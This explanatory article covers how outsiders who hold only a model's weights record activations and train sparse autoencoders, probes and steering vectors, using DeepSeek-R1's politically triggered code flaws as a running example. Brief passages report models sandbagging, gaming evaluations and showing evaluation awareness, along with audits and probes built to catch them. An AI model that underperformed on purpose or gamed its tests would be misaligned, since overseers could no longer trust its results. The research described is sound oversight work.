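# Building interpretability tools from scratch for a model when you hold only its weights

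## What someone holding only the weights has and lacks

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the weights. Some companies keep them private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, release some models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, but they usually keep the training text and code private. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Outsiders can study an open-weight model this way, but they have some handicaps, which matter most when the model misbehaves and nobody who trained it will help.

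For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), analysts at the security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. This meant that no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could affect the results. They set the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. With no trigger words in the instruction, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, though Tibet has no bearing on how to write a safe program. Each wording produced 250 programs, so the increase amounts to about twenty more vulnerable ones, and chance alone would produce a few unusual results among the 121 wordings the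 analysts tried. Stronger evidence is that mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government bans, also raised the rate.

The analysts wrote that they lacked the information to judge the cause. They guessed that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Communist Party values, as Chinese rules require, and that the model may have come to associate certain names with bad things in general, including bad code. The guess is plausible, but no one could confirm it from the download.

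### What the download contains

Someone with weights-only access has only the model's parameters, tokenizer and architecture description from the developer. The largest files hold the parameters. A small file holds the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. Another file describes the architecture, meaning how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect.

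Someone who holds a model's weights can do much more with it than a customer of a closed model can. They can run the model on any text as often as their hardware allows, record every intermediate number, change those numbers partway through a computation, and train the model further on other data. The British government's AI Security Institute found further training an effective way to remove sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests, but noted that outside testers do not always have the access it requires.

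Someone who runs the raw weights can also tell roughly where a behaviour comes from. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It would plan the task in detail in the reasoning text before its answer, then refuse in one sentence. CrowdStrike pointed out that no outside filter was running, so the refusal had to come from the weights.

### What stays with the developer

A developer could test CrowdStrike's guess by searching the training data for every document and example conversation that mentions Tibet and reading what surrounds the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more formal methods under the heading of training-data attribution. One looks for stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training text. Others estimate how the parameters would have changed if a given training example had been given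 more or less weight. All of these methods require the training data, which open-weight releases normally leave out, though a few developers publish it, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models.

Someone holding only the weights also lacks the training records, including the reward signals, which are the scores that tell a model during training which answers to favour. In one harmless example, OpenAI's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to one of many small incentives in training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the source was a style option named "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A reward signal for that style had accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and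 a feedback loop in training spread them to other styles. OpenAI switched the style off and removed the signal. An outsider with the same weights could have counted the goblin mentions and might well have noticed that they clustered under one style instruction, but only people with access to the training set-up could have seen the faulty reward.

Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developer saves during training. If one copy lacks a bad habit and a later one has it, the cause lies in the training between them. Outsiders can sometimes make a cruder version of this comparison, because many developers publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model made from it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared the internal activity of models fine-tuned from Google's small Gemma 3 1B with that of the unmodified model, and ranked the features that fine-tuning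 had strengthened most. Such a comparison is less informative for a commercial chat model, because everything the company did to turn the base model into a product lies between the two copies, and an outsider can't tell which part of it caused a given change.

The developer may have its own interpretability tools, with labels that its staff have already checked. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes features that Anthropic's researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model whose weights the company keeps private. Someone who holds only a model's weights has to build equivalent tools from those weights and the model's activations.

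### One token at one layer

Take the phrase "code for an industrial control system based in Tibet" and feed it to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that is small enough for a single graphics card. Suppose that the tokenizer makes "Tibet" one token. The model looks that token up in a table and gets a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. It then passes the vector through 36 layers in turn, and each layer has two parts that matter here. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "Tibet" can come to reflect that the phrase is about an industrial control system. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts produce 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to the ones already there. For layer 20:

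vector after layer 20 = vector after layer 19 + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer, such as "Tibet" after layer 20, is an activation. Researchers also record activations inside the attention and MLP parts, but they usually use the residual stream because it combines the contributions of all earlier layers. If the phrase is nine tokens long, the residual stream yields 9 × 36 = 324 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

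### Why researchers look for directions

Noting what activates each of a model's neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs, is a poor way to understand the model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, proper names and fragments of program code. In a 2020 study cited by *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. So a neuron that fires at "Tibet" might be responding to a place name, a political topic, or something unrelated to either.

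The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this if each concept has a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across all 4,096 numbers, and the directions need not all be perpendicular. Researchers call such a direction a feature and measure how strongly it is present by projecting the activation onto it, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

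Packing directions closely causes interference, because a projection onto one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature that is not exactly perpendicular to it. This interference is small when few features are active. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/64 (one over the square root of 4,096). If 64 other features of equal strength are active at "Tibet", their overlaps partly cancel and total roughly √64 × 1/64, or an eighth of the signal, so the feature is still easy to read. With 4,096 others active, the interference would be about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, since a model may have room for a great many features only if few are active on any one token.

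Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. Even without superposition, there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one of the residual stream's 4,096 positions, because nothing gives any single position a special status. But researchers have found some concepts that are not straight directions. Finding one direction for a concept also doesn't show that it is the only one. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but other structures that also carry refusal may remain unfound. The same doubt would apply to a direction found behind DeepSeek-R1's bad code.

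Three tools for working with directions recur throughout the field.

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, known as a latent, has a direction of its own and is a candidate feature that still needs a label.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from examples they have sorted beforehand, such as honest and dishonest answers. It then detects that one property in new activations, and it can find only what its makers thought to look for.
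- Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, and watching how the output changes. In symbols, h becomes h + αd, where h is the activation, d the direction and α a number that strengthens the feature when positive and suppresses it when negative.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a Qwen3 model that began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ran the activations through an SAE, ranked the latents by strength, and found a very active one, number 6159, that corresponded to Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the model answered only in English. This is one example chosen by the people who built the tool, but anyone with the weights and the SAE could repeat it. The experiment does not explain why training left the model liable to drift into Chinese. To find that out, one would want the training records.

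### Who works this way

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is probably the most visible outsider. It released SAEs for one layer in each of two Meta models, trained on a public collection of real chatbot conversations (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). It then made the first public SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*) and later one for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B and another set of SAEs for a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

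Governments also have an interest, since they may have to judge models they did not train. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, reports an exercise in which one group prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another group tried to identify those models, partly from their internals. Probes and SAEs helped somewhat but proved fragile.

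Many of the rest are individuals. Neuronpedia, a public website where people can browse and steer the features of dozens of models, lists SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, and by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's gpt-oss. One independent builder has published *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of its model and uses only programming text.

Neuronpedia hosts these alongside suites made by the models' own developers, and the two are easy to confuse. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, partly because the cost of a comprehensive suite had kept such research mostly inside industry. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a successor that covers every layer of Gemma 3. Qwen-Scope does the same for seven Qwen models.

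The most important difference is the text used to train the SAEs, because an SAE can learn only from the activations that text produces. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main suites. Google and Alibaba used proprietary text, which in Alibaba's case came from the models' own training data, while the Fudan group used SlimPajama, a public collection. An outsider has to guess which public text resembles the model's training data, and if the chosen text lacks the kind of material that caused a bad habit, the SAE may have no latent for that habit. A developer's suite can also be trained on the wrong version of the model. Google trained the Gemma 2 SAEs mainly on base models, and Alibaba did so for six of its seven, but the version that misbehaves in public is nearly always the chat model. For that reason, the researchers behind the 2026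 comparison trained their SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, using a public dataset. Most models have no suite. *The Model Organism Lottery* limits its SAE tests to models derived from Gemma 3 1B because ready-made SAEs exist for so few others.

Someone with the leaked or stolen weights of a closed model can record its activations, probe them and steer the model, just as any other holder of weights alone can. But they have no shared tools to start from, because no outsider has had the chance to train an SAE on the model, and its developer keeps any it has trained private.

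## Running the model and recording its activations

An outsider whose model has no published SAEs has to begin by running it on a large amount of text and saving its activations. Goodfire says a smaller model needs tens of millions of tokens and one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. It collected 3 billion tokens for its first pass, about half as much text as English Wikipedia. Processing that many would take 347 days at 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, so most of the work in this step is making the model run fast.

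### Why research libraries are too slow

Researchers who study small models mostly use Hugging Face Transformers, a free library with standard implementations of popular open-weight models. It runs on PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks, which lets a researcher attach a hook to any layer. A hook is a function that runs whenever the layer finishes and can copy the layer's output. Recording the activation at the token "Tibet" after layer 20 of Qwen3-8B takes about ten lines of code. TransformerLens, a library made for interpretability, reimplements each model with hook points throughout.

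This works well for a model that fits on one graphics card (GPU), but the largest models don't. A trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and an H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, tried an existing tool, LogitLens4LLMs, on models that need several GPUs, and it ran out of memory on Llama 3.1 70B. They rebuilt it to run across four GPUs and tested it on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where it reached 0.6 tokens a second because it ran the model again for every layer. Their own program, which records all layers in a single pass, reached 20 to 25. The paper's speeds for larger models are harder to trust, since the caption above them still contains the note "Replace dummy values with measured results".

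Hooks also slow down models that do fit. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, timed several recording methods on an H100 with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks per layer, PyTorch's hooks added 34% to 60% to the running time. The library nnsight added 54% to 71%. The option in Transformers that returns every layer's activations ran out of memory with 64 texts in a batch, because it keeps them all on the GPU until the batch has finished.

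The delay has two causes. First, a hook is Python code that runs on the main processor (CPU), so the GPU has to wait for it. This also rules out CUDA graphs, a common optimisation in which the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations without waiting for instructions. Second, copying activations from the GPU to main memory holds up the next computation by default.

Transformers is slow even with no hooks attached. The AI Security Institute estimated in its April 2026 post *vLLM-Lens* that Transformers runs about ten times slower than vLLM. vLLM is an inference server, a program that companies use to serve a model to many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are the two leading open-source inference servers, and both can spread a model over many GPUs.

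Companies want text from these servers, so the servers offer little access to activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes an add-on, notes that the standard vLLM package does not let users read or change a model's internal states. Yu and colleagues found that a later version, 0.17, exposes some of them, but only for a technique that speeds up text generation. Anyone who wants activations at full speed therefore has to modify a server or use one that someone else has modified. Goodfire modified a copy of SGLang because it judged that SGLang would need fewer changes, and the AI Security Institute wrote a plug-in for vLLM.

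### Prefill and decode

A server handles each request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode it generates the answer one token at a time, and every new token needs another pass through all the layers. Prefill is much faster per token because the GPU can work on thousands of tokens in parallel, whereas in decode it spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

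Prefill is enough for recording activations, even when studying the model's own answers. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at token 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50. Apart from small rounding effects, that vector is the same whether the model wrote token 50 itself or received it in a prompt.

Suppose a researcher wants DeepSeek-R1's activations while it writes a program for the control system in Tibet. The server first generates the program at decode speed, and the researcher saves the output as text. They then submit the original prompt, the reasoning and the program as one long prompt, and record the activations during prefill. If they later want a different layer, they repeat only the second step, which is fast. The sample code in the vLLM-Lens documentation uses the same method, limiting the answer to a single token when it requests activations.

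Goodfire recorded activations only during prefill, which also simplified its program. CUDA graphs help mostly during decode, so its engineers left out support for them.

### Finding the token that each vector belongs to

Servers gain much of their speed by rearranging the text they receive, and someone recording activations has to undo the rearrangement.

The server merges requests as they arrive, which is called continuous batching. During prefill, it lays the tokens of unrelated texts end to end. If three texts of 300, 1,200 and 500 tokens arrive together, a hook receives a single table of 2,000 vectors with no mark where one text stops and the next begins. The texts don't affect each other's activations, because the server blocks attention between them. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) saves only the last vector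 of such a table. This works for the single prompt in its example, but with three prompts it would return only the last prompt's vector, without raising an error.

The server also cuts long prompts into pieces to limit memory use. If the pieces are 4,096 tokens long, a 10,000-token document arrives in three captures, and its 5,000th token is number 904 in the second. To place a vector, the program that writes the activations to disk needs the vector's source text, the piece of that text, and the position where the piece began. Goodfire's program saves this information with every stretch of text. vLLM-Lens gets it from vLLM's records, which list where each request starts in the merged table. Goodfire also found that some of SGLang's record fields mean different things in prefill and in decode, so code that is right for one phase can be wrong for the other.

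Mistakes in recording are hard to notice during training. An SAE trains on shuffled vectors and never uses the text, so it will train normally even if every vector is attached to the wrong word. The error appears only when someone labels the latents. If the positions are off by one, a latent that responds to "Tibet" will seem to respond to whatever word comes next. The simplest protection is to run a few texts through plain Transformers as well and compare the vectors. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia, in *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026), reports checking this newer recording tool's output on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability tools, and finding several cases where the other tools were wrong.

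### Splitting the model over several GPUs

Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight GPUs at a time using tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result. The GPUs then add their parts together and all receive the total, once after the layer's attention and once after its MLP.

Before the GPUs combine their results, each one has only a fragment of the vector, so a researcher recording at that point would have to collect eight fragments and join them correctly. Afterward, every GPU has the same complete vector. Goodfire therefore recorded the residual stream just after the MLP's output was added to it. vLLM-Lens records at the same point, and on only one GPU of the group, since the other copies are identical. For steering, however, the plug-in has to add the steering vector on every GPU, because all of them use the result in the next layer.

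Even larger set-ups also divide the layers among machines. One machine might hold layers 1 to 15 and a second might hold layers 16 to 30, so the activations for layer 20 exist only on the second. Yu and colleagues chose a more general solution for their tool, DMI-Lib. Each GPU saves the data it has, with a tag that gives its place in the split, and a later program joins the pieces. This can record data that no single GPU holds in full, but it leaves more work for afterwards.

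Another advantage of the residual stream is that Yu and colleagues could record it in Qwen3-0.6B without changing a single bit of the model's output. Recording some of the intermediate values inside attention changed the output slightly, because the hook prevented the GPU from merging neighbouring operations.

### Moving the vectors off the GPU

A vector in Kimi K2 has 7,168 numbers, which take about 14 kilobytes at the usual two bytes each. At 14,000 tokens a second, the speed Goodfire reached, one layer produces about 200 megabytes a second. The connection between a GPU and main memory can carry many times that, but recording can still slow the model if the GPU stops and waits during each copy. In a test by Yu and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B, the built-in recording option in Transformers doubled the time of a prefill step but added only 11% to a decode step. Prefill produces vectors for many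 tokens at once, so each copy is much larger.

Goodfire's solution was to let the model continue while the copying happens in the background:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory, which takes very little time.
2. The program adds a short note to a queue in main memory. It records where the copy is, which tokens it covers, and a signal that will show when the copy is complete.
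3. A separate thread on the CPU waits for that signal and moves the vectors to main memory.
4. Another CPU thread separates the texts, attaches their positions, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib with a similar design and measured it more fully. On Qwen3-1.7B, it added 1.4% overhead to a prefill step and 5% to a decode step. The approach seems sound, since two groups arrived at similar designs on different servers, though only one published a comparison with the alternatives.

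Background copying can't help when the model produces data faster than the connection can carry it. Yu and colleagues deliberately exceeded this limit by recording at 325 points during prefill, including the attention patterns, which are very large. The run took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal, and reserving more GPU memory only delayed the slowdown. Their tool can skip some requests when this happens, which in one test cut the added time from 692% to 56%. Skipping requests would be a problem for a company monitoring its users, but a researcher collecting training data for an SAE can run more texts to make up for the lost ones.

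### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that speed the whole job looks like this:

3,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 14,000 per second ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours, or 2.5 days

60 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 480 GPU-hours

Ten such machines running in parallel would use the same 480 GPU-hours and finish in about six hours, which matches Goodfire's account of an overnight run. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

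The saved activations for a single layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Uncompressed, they would have taken up about 43 terabytes.

These are Goodfire's own figures, and the company sells interpretability work, so it has a reason to present them well. But the arithmetic is consistent, and the storage figure is about what one would expect from the size of Kimi's vectors. The 480 GPU-hours cover only the recording, not the months of engineering that may have preceded it or the time to generate any text Kimi wrote itself, which has to happen at decode speed. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the data and used the same modified server to steer Kimi in the middle of its reasoning.

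### vLLM-Lens

An outsider no longer has to modify a server alone, because the AI Security Institute has released vLLM-Lens, free software developed by Alan Cooney. After installing it, a researcher adds one setting to an ordinary vLLM request to name the layers they want, and the activations come back with the answer. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in large models. The institute cites Read and colleagues, who found that GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) showed awareness of being evaluated, but did not find the same in smaller models.

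vLLM-Lens's developers tested its speed by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older Meta model that fits on one GPU, and recording one layer of the residual stream at every token. vLLM-Lens finished 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording.

The developers caution that they ran the comparison on the same computer cluster they had tuned their own tool for, and that they used the other libraries' default settings, changing only the batch size to avoid running out of memory. In a trial, an unfinished new version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four. The benchmark used nnsight 0.6.3 and the current release is 0.8.4, so the tenfold gap has probably shrunk a great deal. However, the developers expect their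 tool's lead to be larger in real audits, where a researcher may want to steer one request, probe another and question the model in a third, all in the same batch.

The finding that Transformers and TransformerLens are slow is the firmer result, since it agrees with what Yu and colleagues found about hooks. If the speed ratio held for a small project's job, the job would take about one day on one GPU with vLLM-Lens instead of 45 days with TransformerLens.

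vLLM-Lens also works across several machines, and the institute used it to run lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5 in under five minutes. Its main limitation is that it reads and changes only the residual stream. Anyone who wants attention patterns or values inside the MLP has to add the hooks to its source code. Lin's interp-engine, which Neuronpedia released in August 2026, also builds on vLLM and offers 34 places to read or write, with the same names for every supported model. Lin claims over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the demonstration in the announcement, a single generation with one particular analysis, was about 7 times faster. A server's advantage is largest when many requests run together, which may account for the difference.

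### nnsight and the shared service NDIF

The nnsight library is better suited to experiments than to bulk recording. A researcher writes a short block of Python that can refer to any value inside the model, such as the output of layer 20, as if it had already been computed. The library runs that code when the model computes the value, so the researcher can save it, change it, or calculate how changing it would affect the model's answer. This gives access to values that a plain PyTorch hook can't reach, and the same approach works on any PyTorch network.

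Setting `remote=True` runs the same code on hardware belonging to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University operates with money from the US National Science Foundation. According to *NNsight and NDIF*, the researcher's computer sends a description of the experiment to NDIF, which runs it on a model already loaded across several GPUs and returns the results. Many people can therefore share one copy of a model. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that an experiment may occupy the model for only a fraction of a second. Access is free, but only for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one.

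In June 2026 NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four language models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 were "warm", which presumably means that the service loads them on request. The page describes one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40s each. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the large machine has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly 0.7 terabytes and Llama 405B about 0.8 at full precision. The large machine can hold either model but not both, which would explain why neither is kept loaded. Another NDIF page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and offers to load other models on request, including intermediate checkpoints where a developer has published them. Neither page lists a trillion-parameter model.

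NDIF is most useful to people who can't run these models themselves. Its team surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies for the 2026 conference abstract *NDIF* and found a 40% gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models researchers usually study and the best available ones. With NDIF, someone at a small university can now test a direction in DeepSeek-R1 without owning a GPU.

NDIF is a poor fit for training an SAE, though. Thousands of short experiments from different people can share a model, but recording activations on 3 billion tokens would occupy it for days. Downloading a file the size of Goodfire's 33 terabytes would also take about three days at one gigabit per second. An outsider with little money could sensibly use NDIF to find out whether a question is worth pursuing, then rent GPUs and run a modified server to record the activations.

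### Which layer to record

Recording every layer of a large model for billions of tokens is impractical. Desai and colleagues calculate that the activations for 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, across all 80 layers, take up about 2 gigabytes. At that rate, 3 billion tokens would take up about 4 petabytes, more than a hundred times what Goodfire stored. Most outsiders therefore choose one layer, and an SAE for that layer will miss whatever the model computes in other layers.

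The vector at a token mostly reflects the token itself in the first layers and is close to a prediction of the next token in the last layers. Researchers can watch this change by applying the model's final step, which converts vectors to next-token scores, to the vectors of earlier layers. Desai and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which the predictions are scattered at first and sharpen towards the end. Abstract properties, such as whether a request is about politics or whether a program is careless, are more likely to be readable in the layers between the first and the last. Many people pick the middle layer. For example, the sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* hooks layer 16 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

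A small test is a better way to choose a layer than a general rule. A researcher could record activations at just the last token of 400 texts, across all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which would produce only about half a gigabyte of data. They could then train a simple classifier at each layer to see where it best separates the behaviour of interest from normal behaviour.

If half the texts mention Tibet and half do not, the classifier will succeed at almost every layer, because it can detect the word itself. For the problem that CrowdStrike found, the researcher should compare vulnerable and safe programs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote under the same instruction. These are harder to tell apart, so the layers where the classifier can separate them are better candidates. This result is about reading the behaviour and may not hold for changing it. Desai and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024),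 who found that the effect of steering varies a great deal with the model and the layer.

### Which text to use

Without the model's training data, an outsider has to choose other text to run through it. There are three common substitutes.

Web text is free and plentiful and covers a wide range of subjects. But people use a chat model in conversations, where special markers open and close each turn, and ordinary web pages lack these markers. An SAE trained only on web text may have latents for Tibetan history but none for refusing a request.

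Chat logs, which Goodfire used for its Llama SAEs, are closer to how people use the model. These conversations are usually short. In WildChat-1M, a large public set, Yu and colleagues measured averages of 247 tokens per prompt and 400 per answer. The answers generally come from other models, so the activations show how the model processes text it did not write. A researcher can avoid this by keeping only the users' prompts and having the model write its own answers.

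Reasoning traces are the long working-out that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking write before they answer. If the model being studied wrote them, they are the closest match to its real behaviour. They also take the most compute to produce, because the model has to generate every token in decode. For some models, public datasets of traces can make this step unnecessary. Goodfire trained one of its two SAEs for R1 on a mixed set of reasoning text that it generated and published, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a public dataset of maths reasoning.

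Goodfire's work on R1 gives the best evidence that the choice matters. The active features changed strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. Training an SAE only on prompts and answers would therefore leave out most of what is active during reasoning, which can make up most of R1's output.

The boundary between prompt and response can also fall in an unexpected place. Language models often have attention sinks, tokens where the activations are far stronger than usual, and these normally come at the start of a response. In R1, Goodfire found sinks at the end of an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire's explanation is that R1 saw such openings so often in training that it treats them as part of the prompt. This fits Goodfire's steering results, in which steering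 R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed but steering it after the opening phrase worked.

Goodfire said at the time that it had not systematically studied how common this is or what causes it, so the explanation remains a guess. Researchers often leave the first token of each text out of SAE training because its vector is so long that it would dominate the error. A vector ten times longer than the rest counts about a hundred times as much in a squared error. In R1 this would miss the sinks, whatever their cause, because they come several tokens later. Before training, an outsider should plot the average vector length at each position, separately for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and use the plots to decide what to leave out.

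For the security flaws in R1's code, the recording should include the prompt, which mentions Tibet, the reasoning, which contains the plan, and the answer, which contains the vulnerable program. The SAE trained on mathematical reasoning is unlikely to help. CrowdStrike's experiment produced about 30,000 programs. If each took 2,000 tokens of reasoning and code, the total would be about 60 million tokens. An outsider could add all of them to a recording as large as Goodfire's, where they would make up about 2% of the text.

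## Training a sparse autoencoder on the recorded activations

Once the activations are on disk, an outsider can train an SAE on them without running the language model. The SAE is also much smaller than that model. For example, the mathematics SAE in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* has 28,672 latents, and its two main matrices, each 28,672 × 7,168, hold about 411 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The hard part is choosing the settings, because a badly configured SAE can train smoothly and still produce misleading latents.

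### One activation through the SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into latent values, and a decoder, which turns those values back into an activation:

a = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the recorded activation, a is the list of latent values, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned numbers, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. σ is the gate, a rule that sets most of the latent values to zero.

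Qwen3-8B computes a vector of 4,096 numbers at "Tibet" after layer 20. An SAE with 32,768 latents has eight for each of those numbers.

1. The encoder subtracts b_dec, which is usually close to the average activation. What remains is whatever sets this token apart.
2. Each latent has a row of 4,096 numbers in W_enc. The encoder projects the vector onto every row and adds the latent's own offset from b_enc, which gives 32,768 scores.
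3. The gate keeps, say, the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. Each latent also has a direction of 4,096 numbers in W_dec. The decoder multiplies the 64 surviving directions by their scores, adds them up, and adds b_dec back.

Suppose the survivors include a latent that responds to place names, with a score of 9.0, one that responds to mentions of China, with 6.5, and one that responds to politics, with 2.1. Then:

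x̂ = 9.0 × (place-name direction) + 6.5 × (China direction) + 2.1 × (politics direction) + … + b_dec

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates the goal of an SAE with the token "Canada", whose activation one might expect to be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The SAE contains only numbers, so someone has to work out these labels later.

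Training adjusts the tables and offsets to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_s × (sparsity penalty) + λ_p × (penalty for dead latents)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activation vector and its reconstruction, summed over all 4,096 positions. Only some gates need the second term. The third term pushes latents that never fire to become active again. The training program takes a few thousand vectors at a time, computes the loss, changes every parameter slightly to lower it, and repeats. Goodfire shuffles its vectors before writing them to disk, because vectors from the same text resemble each other and should not all end up in the same batch.

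Without the limit on active latents, the SAE could reconstruct each vector perfectly by using 4,096 pairs of latents to copy it position by position (one latent in each pair for positive values and one for negative), which would reveal nothing about the model. When only 64 latents can be active per token, the SAE reconstructs vectors best by learning directions that recur across many texts.

### The gate

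The simplest gate, ReLU, lets every positive score through, so the loss needs a sparsity penalty. The usual choice is the L1 penalty, a weight β times the sum of all the latent values. Goodfire used ReLU with an L1 penalty for its first Llama SAE, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

The L1 penalty makes every active latent too weak. If the right value for a latent is 9 and no other latent is active, training minimises (9 − a)² + βa, where a is the latent's value. The minimum is at a = 9 − β/2, or 8.5 when β = 1. The penalty is also the same for two latents at half strength as for one at full strength. Goodfire thought this might explain the "echo" latents in its SAE, which responded to nearly the same inputs as one another.

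TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it does not shrink the values, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or "Tibet".

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. With k = 64 and a batch of 4,096 vectors, it keeps the 262,144 highest scores in the whole batch, so one token might get 150 latents and another 10. After training, researchers replace this rule with one fixed threshold for all latents, so that they can study a single text without such a batch.

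JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets scores below it to zero, and leaves scores above it unchanged. If the politics latent has a threshold of 3, its score of 2.1 at "Tibet" becomes zero, while a latent with a threshold of 1 would keep the same score. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the output, so researchers train the thresholds with an approximate gradient. They also need a sparsity penalty again, and have to find by trial and error the strength that gives the L0 they want.

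Matryoshka training changes the loss and works with any of these gates. It reconstructs each activation several times from nested parts of the dictionary, for instance from the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768, and adds up the errors. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, so they tend to stay general. In an ordinary SAE, a wide dictionary may split a general feature such as "place in China" into many narrow ones and keep no latent for the general idea. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly worse than an ordinary SAE of the same size.

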